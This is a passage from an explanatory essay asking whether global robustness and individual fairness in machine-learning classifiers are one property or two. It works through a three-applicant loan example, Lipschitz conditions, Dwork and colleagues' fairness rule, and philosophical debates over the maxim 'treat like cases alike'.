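# Global robustness and individual fairness: one property or two?

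## What global robustness and individual fairness each require

Global robustness and individual fairness are requirements on machine-learning models that make decisions, such as recognising photographs, warning pilots of a collision or approving loans. A model is globally robust if it gives the same answer, or nearly the same, to any two inputs that are close together. It is individually fair if it treats similar people similarly. Global robustness comes from work on safety and deliberate attacks, and individual fairness from work on discrimination. Their definitions are hard to tell apart, since both limit how far a model's outputs may differ when its inputs differ only a little.

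### A classifier and three loan applicants

A classifier is a function that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a decision. Many classifiers compute a score, f(x), from the features x, then compare it with a threshold to produce the decision, h(x). Khedr and Shoukry (2022) use this form, with scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, in *CertiFair*, a program that checks neural networks for fairness. If there are more than two possible decisions, the model computes a score for each and picks the decision with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes.

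Suppose a lender uses such a model and three people apply. Incomes and debts are in thousands of dollars, and the scores are invented.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Sex | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | woman | 0.49 | refuse |
| B | 41 | 10 | woman | 0.52 | approve |
| C | 40 | 10 | man | 0.56 | approve |

Judging whether two applicants are close requires a distance, or metric, written d(x, x′), which measures how different two inputs are as a number. For a numerical feature, this can be the difference between the two values. For a category such as sex, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses 0 if the two values match and 1 if they do not. The metric then has to combine the differences on separate features into one number, commonly by taking the largest.

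Under that rule, A is at distance 1 from both B and C, so a $1,000 difference in income oddly counts as much as a difference of sex. This result depends on the units. If income is recorded in single dollars, A and B are 1,000 apart. Khedr and Shoukry rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 before their experiments. With that rescaling, A and B are only 0.01 apart if the lender's incomes run from 0 to $100,000, while A and C are still 1 apart. The examples below use this rescaled distance, called the plain distance.

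A tolerance, written δ, is the largest distance at which two inputs still count as similar. With the plain distance and a tolerance of 0.01, A and B are similar, and C is similar to neither.

### Robustness at one input and at all of them

The current concern with robustness goes back to a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would change the network's answer. They found one for every network and every image they tried, and the changes were hard for a person to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as large made the digits hardly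 readable to a person, but about half were still classified correctly, so the size of the change did not explain the errors.

Local robustness is the absence of such examples around one given input. A classifier is locally robust at the input x₀, with tolerance δ, if

h(x) = h(x₀) for every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ δ.

If A is the given input and the tolerance is 0.01, the rule compares A with every possible applicant within 0.01 of A, including B. The model refuses A and approves B, so it is not locally robust at A. The rule does not compare A with C, because C is too far away, or B with C, because neither is the given input.

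In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that a computer could prove local robustness for networks of a realistic size. They examined five inputs to one network from a prototype of a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. At three of the inputs, they proved that no change of 0.1 or less alters the advice. At a fourth, no change of 0.025 or less alters it, but the program found a change of at most 0.05 that does.

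That unevenness is part of what makes local robustness awkward to use. In a second paper, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, named two drawbacks. A proof about one input does not carry over to inputs that nobody has checked. And somebody has to choose an acceptable tolerance for each input separately, since an input near the decision boundary cannot be expected to withstand much change. Their way round both problems was global robustness, which drops the given input and covers a whole region of inputs at once:

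if d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then |f(x) − f(x′)| < ε, for all x and x′ in the region.

ε is the largest gap between scores that the engineer will accept. Of the three applicants, this rule still compares only A with B, now as one of infinitely many pairs. With ε set at 0.05, the pair passes because the scores differ by 0.03, even though B gets the loan and A does not.

Other researchers state global robustness in terms of decisions. The general definition in Athavale and colleagues' paper is

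if d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then h(x) = h(x′), for all x and x′,

and under it A and B are a violation. This version is far stricter near the decision boundary, so strict that without some exemption for borderline inputs it can rule out every classifier that ever changes its answer. The field has not settled on one wording. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) collects several, including one that amounts to a statistical profile of local robustness over many test inputs, and ends with a call for a precise definition.

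Under any of these wordings, moving from local to global changes what it takes to catch a violation, as Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. When the input is given, the checker knows in advance which answer its neighbours should get, so a single run of the network on one neighbour can expose a fault. Without a given input, no output is wrong by itself, and the checker has to compare outputs, such as the refusal of A and the approval of B, to find a violation. Computer scientists call a requirement that can be checked only by comparing two or more runs of a system a hyperproperty.

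The comparison takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues had to encode two copies of the network, and in 2017 their program could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. By 2023, Boetius and Leue judged that newer methods had made it feasible to prove global requirements.

### The Lipschitz condition

A tolerance works as a cut-off. A pair just outside it escapes altogether, and a pair that is almost identical gets no stricter treatment than a pair at the edge. The Lipschitz condition puts a sliding scale in its place:

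|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

L is the same for every pair, and a smaller L means a steadier model. The condition applies to all three pairs among A, B and C, but with L = 5 and the plain distance, it restricts only A and B. Their scores may differ by at most 0.05, and they differ by 0.03. The scores of A and C may differ by up to 5, which is no limit because scores run from 0 to 1. The same is true of B and C.

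A model that meets the Lipschitz condition also meets a tolerance rule: inputs within δ of each other get scores within L · δ of each other, as *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes in the context of fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) presents the two forms as equivalent. They don't seem to be, because the tolerance rule permits small sudden jumps in score that the Lipschitz condition forbids. Suppose a woman with an income of 40.01 and the same debt as A scored 0.52. Under a tolerance of 0.01 and a permitted gap of 0.05, she and A are an acceptable pair. Under the Lipschitz condition with L = 5, their scores may differ by only 0.0005, so the pair fails by a wide margin.

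A limit on scores also gives a guarantee about decisions. If an applicant's score is a margin s away from the threshold, no input closer than s/L to the applicant's can fall on the other side. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) contains the general result. A is 0.01 below the threshold, so if the lender's model has L = 5, her refusal is guaranteed to stand only for changes smaller than 0.002, which is 200 dollars of income. Somebody who scored 0.9 would be 0.4 above the threshold, and no income change smaller than 8,000 dollars could turn that person's approval into a refusal.

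The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on the size of L, and the known bounds for ordinary networks can be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each of the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. These bounds range from 2.75 to 11, but the bounds of successive layers multiply, giving about 790,000 for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues note that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

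### Individual fairness

Individual fairness began as a response to group fairness, which requires a model to produce comparable results across groups such as women and men, for instance by approving the same share of each. Group fairness does not directly limit how differently the model may treat two particular people.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples of decision-makers who select equal shares of two groups and still treat individuals unfairly. A firm can interview enough minority candidates but deliberately pick weak ones, building a record that seems to justify turning the group away later. An advertiser can show an ad to equal shares of two groups, choosing people in one group who probably want the product and people in the other who almost certainly do not. The third example involves no malice. Suppose the most talented members of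 one group go into engineering and the most talented members of a second group go into finance. An employer who recruits only from finance, at equal rates, gets the less able members of the first group and the best of the second.

Their alternative was to constrain every pair of people directly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y.

M(x) is a set of probabilities, one for each possible decision, so a lender who follows this rule in effect holds a lottery whose odds depend on the applicant. D measures how far apart two such lotteries are. For a yes-or-no decision, one of the measures that Dwork and colleagues consider is the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval. The rule is therefore a Lipschitz condition with L = 1, applied to probabilities. Without a lottery, those chances could differ only by 0 or 1, so the lender would have to give the same decision to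 any two people whose distance is below 1. With a lottery, the chance of approval can rise gradually as applicants become stronger.

The distance d in this rule measures how similar two people are for the task at hand, which may have little to do with how closely their files match. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who differ in obvious ways but may be alike in what matters for their risk of stroke. Dwork and colleagues did not want the lender to set the distance. They expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to continual revision. Where nobody knows the true similarities, they would accept the best approximation society can agree on.

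For loans, one candidate is a distance that leaves out sex. *FairProof* (2024), a method for certifying fairness, uses a distance that gives a weight of 0 to sensitive attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, which should not, on their own, change a decision. All other features get a weight of 1. With the rescaled features, this distance is 0 between A and C, and 0.01 between B and each of the others. A proper metric never puts two distinct points at distance 0, but Dwork and colleagues say explicitly that they do not need that condition.

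The fairness rule now applies to all three pairs. It is strictest for A and C, whose chances of approval must be equal because the distance between them is 0. Suppose the lender approved applicants by lottery, with chances based on their scores. A would have a 49% chance and C a 56% chance, which would violate the rule however the distance was rescaled, because any multiple of 0 is 0. A and B, at 49% and 52%, would also violate the rule, because their distance allows a gap of only one percentage point. But a regulator could reasonably decide that a thousand dollars of income should count for 0.05 instead of 0.01, and then that pair would satisfy the rule.

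### Dependency fairness

A narrower rule looks at the sensitive attribute alone. A model satisfies dependency fairness if changing only a sensitive attribute never changes the prediction. Write s for the sensitive attribute and n for everything else about the applicant:

h(s, n) = h(s′, n) for all s, s′ and n.

Of the three applicants, this rule applies only to A and C, who are identical apart from sex. The model refuses the woman and approves the man, so it fails the rule. The rule does not apply to B, whose income differs from theirs.

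The idea comes from software testing, where *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced a causal measure of discrimination, based on whether the sensitive attribute itself changes the output. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, call the property causal fairness and stress that, unlike local robustness, it is a claim about all inputs. They illustrate it with a model that sees only an applicant's age and the size of the loan. Suppose the model denies requests above 10,000 from people over 60 and approves all others. It is then fair with respect to age for loans up to 10,000 but not for larger ones, since it would deny 15,000 to a 65-year-old and approve the same amount for a 35-year-old. Their method reports where in the input space the bias occurs, but not whether anyone intended it.

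Boetius and Leue, who call this rule dependency fairness, think it is overly simplistic. A lender can satisfy it simply by withholding the sensitive attribute from the model. This does not remove the bias because a postcode can stand in for race and a first name for gender, as Urban and colleagues point out.

### The question and three answers to it

Khedr and Shoukry's definition of individual fairness makes its overlap with robustness easy to see. They give each feature its own tolerance, and two people count as similar if they differ by no more than the tolerance on every feature. The model must give similar people the same decision. With income and debt measured in thousands again, adjusting the tolerances changes which of the three applicants the model must treat alike.

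| Tolerance on income | Tolerance on debt | Tolerance on sex | Pairs that must get the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A and B |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A and B, A and C, B and C |

The same formula gives what an engineer would call a robustness requirement when only the tolerance on income is above zero, and dependency fairness when only the tolerance on sex is.

One view is that global robustness and individual fairness are the same property, and that people who work on robustness and on fairness merely use different measures of similarity. Athavale and colleagues come close to this view when they offer a single definition meant to unify the two. Another view is that they are two properties, because fairness involves requirements that no choice of tolerances can express, for instance about who may decide which people are similar and on what grounds. A third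 view is that the formula describes one property, but that this property is not fairness. A lender that satisfies the formula has shown that its decisions are consistent, but it may still treat everybody badly.

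## Why similar inputs should receive similar predictions

A lender might want A and B to get the same decision because it seems unjust to treat two women differently over a $1,000 difference in income. An engineer might want the same thing because a model whose answer changes with such a small difference probably doesn't work very well. Whether global robustness and individual fairness are one property depends partly on how often the lender's moral concern and the engineer's concern about reliability apply to the same pairs of inputs.

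### What a decision-maker owes to people

The oldest reason is the maxim "treat like cases alike", which philosophers and lawyers associate with Aristotle. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) connects Dwork and colleagues' rule to this maxim. Aristotle himself wrote about proportion, an idea that *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991) applies to voting. If the weight of a vote depended on the voter's rationality, the ratio between the weights of two people's votes would have to match the ratio between their degrees of rationality. Two people would get equal votes only if they were equally rational.

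One justification for the maxim starts from the idea that a decision-maker owes each person a reason. Suppose the lender tells A that it approved C because he earns 40 and owes 10. A also earns 40 and owes 10, so the reason applies to her too. The lender must either approve her or admit that something else about C made the difference. Philosophers call a judgment universalizable if the person making it would judge every relevantly similar case the same way. Waldron adds that nobody may pick the standard of relevance to get the result they want. His example is the only redhead at a party, who announces that redheads should always get a double helping of cake.

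This argument covers only people who are alike in every relevant respect. B earns $1,000 more than A, so if income is relevant, the lender has a reason to approve B that does not apply to A. Dwork and colleagues' formula needs the further premise that a small relevant difference can justify only a small difference in treatment. This is plausible for something that comes in degrees, such as an interest rate. It is harder to defend for a loan that the lender either grants or refuses, because any cutoff can separate people who barely differ, as a minimum driving age does.

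The demand for a relevant difference is better justified for A and C. Fleisher imagines two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one of them from a less wealthy family. If wealth should not count, the distance between them is tiny, say 0.01. But a model trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance and the other a 0.7 chance. That gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the fairness rule allows, and no relevant difference explains it. Likewise, only sex explains the gap of 0.07 between A and C.

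B also has a complaint, even though she got her loan. She earns more than C and owes the same, but her score is lower, at 0.52 against his 0.56. If the lender sets interest rates by score, she will pay a higher rate than C, although his application is weaker. Global robustness with the plain distance doesn't protect either woman from this, because C is at distance 1 from both.

Individual fairness also gives some protection against arbitrary selection. Fleisher describes a college that vets its majority-group applicants carefully, then admits a proportionate number of minority applicants at random. If it admits 10% of each group, comparing admission rates would show no disparity. But every minority applicant has a 10% chance of admission, while a majority applicant with an excellent record might have a 90% chance. Dwork and colleagues' rule forbids that gap if the two applicants' records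 are equally good.

The rule misses another problem with this college, though. Within the minority group, the best student has the same 10% chance as the worst. The formula permits this because it limits differences in treatment but doesn't require any. It omits the less familiar second half of the maxim, that unlike cases should be treated differently.

Restoring the second half would still not be enough. Fleisher describes a system that scores people's risk of reoffending and treats similar people similarly. Its creators then raise everyone's score by the same amount. The differences between scores stay the same, but the system now rates everyone as more dangerous for no reason. A lender could similarly cut every score by 0.1. A, B and C would then score 0.39, 0.42 and 0.46, and all three would lose out, even though the gaps between them had not changed.

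Their complaint would be what philosophers call noncomparative. Waldron explains that a noncomparative standard entitles a person to something because of a fact about that person, regardless of what anyone else gets. In his example, a country's police break up black citizens' demonstrations but leave white citizens' alone. The black demonstrators want their right to demonstrate, so a ban on everybody's demonstrations would not satisfy them. A comparative standard, such as one for the weight of a vote, concerns how one person's share relates to other people's.

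### What makes a prediction reliable

Engineers want similar inputs to receive similar predictions partly because records contain mistakes. A clerk may mistype an income, or an applicant may estimate it from last year's. If the recorded facts are within a distance e of the true ones, a model that gives the same decision to all inputs within e of each other will make the same decision it would have made on the true facts. Under the Lipschitz condition, the mistake can change the score by at most L · e, which is 0.05 for an error of $1,000 if L = 5. The guarantee has to be global because the engineer checks the model before anyone knows who will apply or which records will be wrong.

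Measurement error also matters to the argument about persons. Waldron points out that two objects may weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a fine balance and both weigh a pound on a grocer's scale. Which scale to use depends on the purpose. IQ tests reveal large differences among adults, but he thinks a crude measure of the ability to reason is enough for deciding who may vote. So "alike" always involves a margin of error, which works like a tolerance. If the lender cannot measure income more finely than $1,000, A and B may really be equals, and the maxim applies to them without the extra premise about small differences. This supports a rule with a tolerance, but gives no particular support to the sliding scale of the Lipschitz condition, which also restricts differences too large to be measurement errors.

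Deliberate changes are a worse problem than accidental ones, because an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples did more harm than much larger random noise, so performing well on average under random errors is weak evidence that a model is safe against an attacker. This is a reason for a rule with no exceptions, since an attacker can target any exception.

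Loan applicants can manipulate their inputs too. A could make her file identical to B's by adding $1,000 to her stated income. An honest applicant with A's finances would then lose out to a dishonest one, which is a fairness problem as well as a security problem. The Lipschitz condition limits how much an applicant can gain from a lie to L times the size of the lie, but a large enough lie can still be worth telling.

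The last reason concerns the quantity that the model is trying to predict. Suppose a score is meant to estimate an applicant's true chance of repaying, p(x), and that this chance varies smoothly:

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

K is the fastest rate at which the true chance can change. If the model's scores for two applicants differ by more than the true chances can, some of the gap must be error:

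|f(x) − p(x)| + |f(x′) − p(x′)| ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)| − K · d(x, x′).

The left side is the model's total error on the two applicants. If $1,000 of income changes the chance of repaying by at most one percentage point, then K = 1. The scores of A and B differ by three points, so the model's total error on them must be at least two points. An auditor can work this out without knowing whether either woman would repay.

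A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 passes the test but may be useless. The premise that similar inputs should receive similar predictions can also be false. If a housing benefit stops at an income of $41,000, B may be noticeably worse off than somebody who earns slightly less, and a model that gave them similar predictions would be making a mistake.

### A typing error, a road sign and an accurate prejudice

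Suppose A actually earns 41, but a clerk typed 40. An engineer would object that A was denied the loan because of a trivial error. A would object that she has exactly the same income, debt and sex as B, who was approved. A rule that gave the same decision to any two files within 0.01 of each other would have prevented both problems. The engineer and A want this check for different reasons, but the difference hardly matters here.

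Suppose that a self-driving car photographs a stop sign, and one changed pixel makes its classifier label it a speed limit sign. All the engineer's reasons apply, since the change may come from a camera fault or sabotage, and no single pixel turns one kind of sign into another. The reasons about persons do not apply, because the images have no claims against the car and the car has not treated one person worse than another. Passengers hurt in the crash have a serious complaint that the car should have stopped, but this complaint is noncomparative, because it would hold even if every other car misread the sign too. A comparison would matter if, for example, the classifier misread signs more often in one part of town, but it would be a comparison between residents, which the distance between two images would not express.

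A and C are the opposite case. A clerk might occasionally tick the wrong box for sex, which gives an engineer some reason to want the same decision for both files. The argument from smoothness is stronger, but it depends on whether sex is related to repayment. If it isn't, the true chances for A and C are equal and the gap of 0.07 is pure error. If men with these finances do repay more often, the gap might be accurate, and the engineer's objection would disappear.

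The fairness objection can remain even when treating people differently makes a model more accurate. Fleisher imagines a university that uses a model to pick students who will succeed. The model learns to prefer white applicants, which makes it highly accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. Fleisher still thinks the model's use of race is unfair. If he is right, the demand for a relevant difference is not the same as a demand for accuracy, since a fact can help predict an outcome even if the decision-maker ought to ignore it.

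### Westen's objection

Everything said so far about persons relies on a prior idea of which facts are relevant. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the maxim "treat like cases alike" adds nothing to that idea, and that it has lasted for thousands of years because it is empty.

*Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (Burton, 1982) sets out Westen's argument against the maxim that like people should be treated alike before attacking it. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the maxim applies to nobody, and if it means alike in some respect, everybody must get the same treatment. It must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally, which only a moral rule can identify. But that rule also determines how to treat the people it covers, so applying it to each person in turn will treat like cases alike without any further principle. Westen concluded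 that equality should be "banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm", partly because he thought the word led people into mistakes.

Dwork and colleagues' formula can reproduce both absurd readings. If a regulator sets the distance between any two different people at 1, the formula permits every possible set of decisions, because chances of approval never differ by more than 1. If the regulator sets every distance at 0, everybody must have the same chance. Fleisher argues that the formula cannot be a definition of fairness, because people must already know which differences are fair to consider before they can use it. The robustness formula depends just as heavily on its distance, although an engineer can sometimes set that distance by measuring how far off a sensor tends to be.

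Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He held that it is still necessary, because we have no other concept for recognising that treating people differently matters. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that equality is empty because of what the word means. The loan example seems to favour Westen. If an income of 40 and a debt of 10 qualify an applicant for a loan, A is entitled to one whether or not C exists. If the lender refused her for being a woman, it wronged her even if no man applied that year, so C's approval is only evidence of the wrong.

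Burton replies that rules have the same problem, because applying them also takes judgments of likeness. Suppose a state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether hanging an effigy is speech. A court has to decide whether it is more like criticising the governor in public or more like hanging a person. On this view, Westen's method would eliminate rules along with equality, which Burton takes as a reason to reject the method. The reply has more force when somebody is deciding whether to record a waiter's tips or a student's grant as "income" than when a finished classifier compares a number with a threshold, which requires no analogies.

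Waldron, reviewing a later book by Westen, accepts much of the analysis but thinks a deeper idea of equality can help people choose between rules. His example is Israel's distribution of gas masks during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991. The government issued masks to citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, and said there were not enough for everyone. It could claim to be applying its rule equally. Waldron compares that rule with two others. Giving masks first to rescue workers improves everybody's chance of getting help. Giving them first to people without a sealed room might, in his invented figures, cut those people's risk of harm from 50% to nearly the 10% everyone else faces. He argues that equal concern for everyone's interests supports both rules and counts against putting citizens first, which does nothing for noncitizens. That principle gives no reason to prefer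 one of these two rules to the other.

This is a good answer to the charge that equality is only rhetoric. But it doesn't defend the formula, because equal concern affects the choice of distance, which people make before they write the formula down.

Christopher Peters (1997) identifies a version of the maxim that has content of its own, on which one person's treatment is in itself a reason to treat an identical person the same way. Suppose the lender approved C by mistake, and nobody with his finances should be borrowing. On this version, A has a claim to be approved too. Peters rejects the principle, arguing that it either supplies no independent reason or contradicts itself.

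Dwork and colleagues' formula looks closer to this version than to the tautology that Westen attacked. A regulator can declare sex irrelevant without deciding whether an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 should get a loan. The distance then makes A and C alike without determining what they should get. So the formula has content, because it forbids approving C and refusing A whichever decision is correct. But a lender can comply by making the same mistake with both applicants, and a lender that corrects its mistake with A but not with C violates the formula.

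Peters (1999) denies that uncertainty about moral norms justifies a presumption of equal treatment, because nobody has shown that equal treatment is likely to turn out better. This challenges the natural defence of consistency, that a lender who doesn't know which decision is correct had better treat similar applicants alike. A simple example supports Peters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that applicants like A and C should get loans, and that otherwise neither should. Approving both gives 0.8 expected mistakes, approving one gives exactly 1, and refusing both gives 1.2. Consistency therefore reduces expected mistakes only if the lender chooses the decision more likely to be correct, and at even odds it makes no difference.

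But if A and C are alike in every relevant respect, and one is approved and the other refused, one of the decisions must be wrong, and an auditor can know this without knowing which. This is useful with a model that gives no reasons for its scores, because the auditor can change the sex on a file and run it again to see whether sex affected the result. Westen's objection does not apply to this use of comparison, because he was arguing about what makes a decision wrong, while the auditor is trying to find out whether something went wrong. An engineer does the same when she compares a photograph of a stop sign with a copy that differs by one pixel.

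## The case for one property: the same formula with a different distance

Several groups of computer scientists have concluded that an auditor who changes the sex on a loan file is testing for the same property as an engineer who changes one pixel in an image of a stop sign, and that the two tests differ only in which input changes should not affect the output.

### One definition for photographs and people

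The broadest claim of this kind comes from Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*. They define a property called input-output robustness, starting with a single pair of inputs. A model has the property for x and x′ if

d(x, x′) ≤ δ implies D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ ε.

Here d is a distance between inputs, D is a distance between outputs, and δ and ε are the tolerances on d and D. Like robustness, the property can be local or global. The different wordings of global robustness correspond to different choices of D. If D is the gap between two scores, the condition limits that gap. If D is 0 for identical decisions and 1 for different ones, any ε below 1 requires identical decisions.

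Gupta and colleagues get three familiar properties from this condition by changing d. For adversarial robustness, d compares images pixel by pixel. For individual fairness, the inputs are people and d compares their features. Semantic robustness requires the same label for images that show similar things, even if their pixels differ a lot, as they may when one image is a lower-contrast copy of the other. To measure this similarity, a separate AI model converts each image into a shorter list of numbers representing its content, and d is the distance between the two lists.

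Semantic robustness supports the case for one property. *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Doherty, Wicker and colleagues, 2023) names two differences between individual fairness and adversarial robustness. First, individual fairness covers all inputs, but so does global robustness. Second, individual fairness uses a distance designed for the task, while attacks on classifiers generally use a standard geometric one. But semantic robustness also uses a distance designed for the task, and nobody calls it fairness, so such a distance can't be what makes a robustness property a fairness property.

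Gupta and colleagues also built a program that checks both properties the same way, once it is given the distance to use. It records every decision a model makes and raises an alarm when a new input is close to an earlier one that got a different decision. They ran it on image classifiers, some with more than 350 million parameters, and on models that make decisions about people.

Group fairness, the other main kind of fairness, would need a different program. A program that monitors whether a lender approves equal shares of women and men only has to keep a few running totals. But to monitor individual fairness or robustness, it has to keep every past decision, because any of them might conflict with the next one. In this respect, individual fairness has more in common with robustness than with group fairness.

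The two requirements can share a formula and still be treated as separate. *fAux* (2022), a method for testing individual fairness, puts both into the same form but treats them as different tests. It describes robustness testing as a search for weaknesses to anomalous inputs, and fairness testing as a search for sensitivity to protected attributes. The tests therefore differ in their purpose and in which pairs they compare, but they decide whether a given pair passes in the same way.

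### One rule with a blank in it

Athavale and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first definition that unifies global robustness and fairness for neural networks. It leaves a blank for what makes two inputs similar:

if x and x′ are similar, and the model's confidence in its decision on x is above κ, then h(x) = h(x′).

Confidence is the highest probability that the model assigns to any decision, and the threshold κ exempts borderline cases. For robustness, they fill in the blank with

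d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ δᵢ for every feature i.

For fairness, they fill it in with

d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) > 0 for every sensitive feature i, and d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ δᵢ for every other feature i.

Each feature has its own tolerance, δᵢ. In the fairness condition, the tolerance on each non-sensitive categorical feature is 0.5. The distance between two values of such a feature is either 0 or 1, so the values must match.

Suppose the lender checks robustness with a tolerance of 1 on income and debt, both in thousands, and 0.5 on sex. The robustness condition then compares A with B, who are both women. The fairness condition compares A with C and B with C, but not A with B. So the two conditions fit the same rule but have no pairs in common. For a category like sex, they can never share a pair, because robustness requires the two people to match on it and fairness requires them to differ.

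The two formulas also differ in slightly more than the distance. An applicant is at distance 0 from herself under any distance, so every tolerance rule counts her as similar to herself. Athavale and colleagues' fairness condition doesn't, because it requires the two applicants in a pair to differ in sex, so no distance can reproduce it. The simplest repair is to drop that requirement, which amounts to using a distance that gives sex a weight of 0. The repaired rule compares two women or two men as well as a woman and a man.

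Fu, Wang and colleagues define global robustness in *REGLO*, a method for repairing networks that fail a global requirement. A network is globally robust if no change from a permitted set, applied to any input in a region, moves the output by more than ε. If the set contains every change below a certain size, this is ordinary global robustness. If it contains only changes to sensitive features, this is dependency fairness with a small difference in output allowed.

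Fu and colleagues also show how to turn dependency fairness into a distance. The distance between two inputs is the size of the difference in their sensitive features if their other features are equal, and infinite otherwise. A and C are 1 apart, and B is infinitely far from both. With this distance, the unifiers' slogan is literally true of dependency fairness.

Their paper also misstates individual fairness in its formal definition. The text correctly describes it as a requirement on inputs that differ only in sensitive features, but the definition as printed holds the sensitive features fixed and lets everything else vary. A lender who followed it would have to give all women nearly the same score whatever their finances, and could still give men a quite different score. The error is easy to correct, but no one could detect it from the formula alone, because the wrong rule is as well formed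 as the right one.

### Fairness as stability

Robustness researchers usually talk about one input and a change to it, while fairness researchers talk about two people. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proves in its first proposition that individual fairness, in its Lipschitz form, is equivalent to stability under bounded changes, so this difference in description doesn't matter.

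To state it, let T be any way of altering files, so that T(x) is the altered version of the file x. T might add $500 to every income, or alter one applicant's file and leave the rest alone. T has size at most ρ if it moves no file farther than ρ from where it started. The proposition is that these two statements are equivalent:

1. For all x and x′, the predictions for x and x′ differ by at most L · d(x, x′).
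2. For every ρ > 0, no alteration of size at most ρ changes any prediction by more than L · ρ.

Taturyan and colleagues phrase the second statement in terms of probability distributions. They take a distribution with all its probability on a single applicant, alter it, and compare the resulting predictions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When all the probability is at one point, this is the distance between the two predictions, so the statement reduces to the one above.

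The proof from fairness to stability takes two steps.

1. Take any file x and any alteration T of size at most ρ. By definition, d(x, T(x)) ≤ ρ.
2. By the Lipschitz condition, the predictions for x and T(x) differ by at most L · d(x, T(x)), which is at most L · ρ.

The proof from stability to fairness depends on choosing a convenient alteration.

1. Take any two files x and x′, and let ρ be the distance between them.
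2. Let T turn x into x′ and leave every other file as it is. No file moves farther than ρ, so T has size at most ρ.
3. By stability, the predictions for x and T(x) differ by at most L · ρ. But T(x) is x′ and ρ is d(x, x′), so this is the Lipschitz condition for the pair.

For A and B, the convenient alteration adds $1,000 to A's income and does nothing else.

The proof needs one more step for A and C, because a fairness distance that ignores sex puts them at distance 0 and the proposition only covers ρ above 0. Turning A's file into C's is an alteration of size at most ρ for every positive ρ. Their scores therefore differ by at most L · ρ for every positive ρ, so the scores must be equal. The equivalence still holds for a distance that ignores sex, which is the kind most needed for fairness.

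The proof is short because the result is close to a restatement of the Lipschitz condition. The result does remove one apparent difference between the two fields. Mathematically, the limit on the two predictions is the same whether C is another person or A with one entry changed.

Taturyan and colleagues also treat group fairness as a form of stability, but they change the make-up of a population instead of an individual's file. In their example, a model gives a positive outcome to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, which falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1. The overall rate stays the same for every π only if the two groups' rates are equal.

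This breadth weakens the argument as much as it strengthens it. Equal group rates and individual fairness are both forms of stability, but they are different requirements, as Dwork and colleagues showed with examples of unfair selection at equal rates. So being forms of stability does not make two requirements the same. The better evidence for treating global robustness and individual fairness as one property is narrower. Both concern the same kind of change, in which one input moves a limited distance. Taturyan and colleagues limit their claim to the mathematics and do not try to settle what fairness ought to be.

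### Why the rule has to be global

Some researchers separate robustness from fairness by how much of the input space each one covers. *Fairify* (2022), a method for verifying fairness, contrasts adversarial robustness, which protects the neighbourhood of one input, with individual fairness, which needs a guarantee everywhere. Urban and colleagues seem to say the opposite, describing individual fairness as a local property that coincides with robustness under a particular distance and contrasting it with their own causal fairness, which is global. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), a method for training networks to be fair, recognises both local and global individual fairness and notes that the global form implies the local one, but not vice versa.

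These descriptions are compatible if the scope of a rule and its distance are separate choices.

| Distance | One given input and its neighbours | Every pair of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the raw features | Local robustness | Global robustness |
| Similarity for the task | Local individual fairness | Global individual fairness |

*Fairify* compares local robustness with global individual fairness, which differ in both scope and distance. Urban and colleagues had in mind a method that certifies fairness around one person at a time. The claim that global robustness and individual fairness are one property is about the right-hand column, where only the distance differs.

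A formula from Doherty and colleagues shows how the columns are related. They measure a model's unfairness as the largest value of

|f(x) − f(x′)| over all x, and over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

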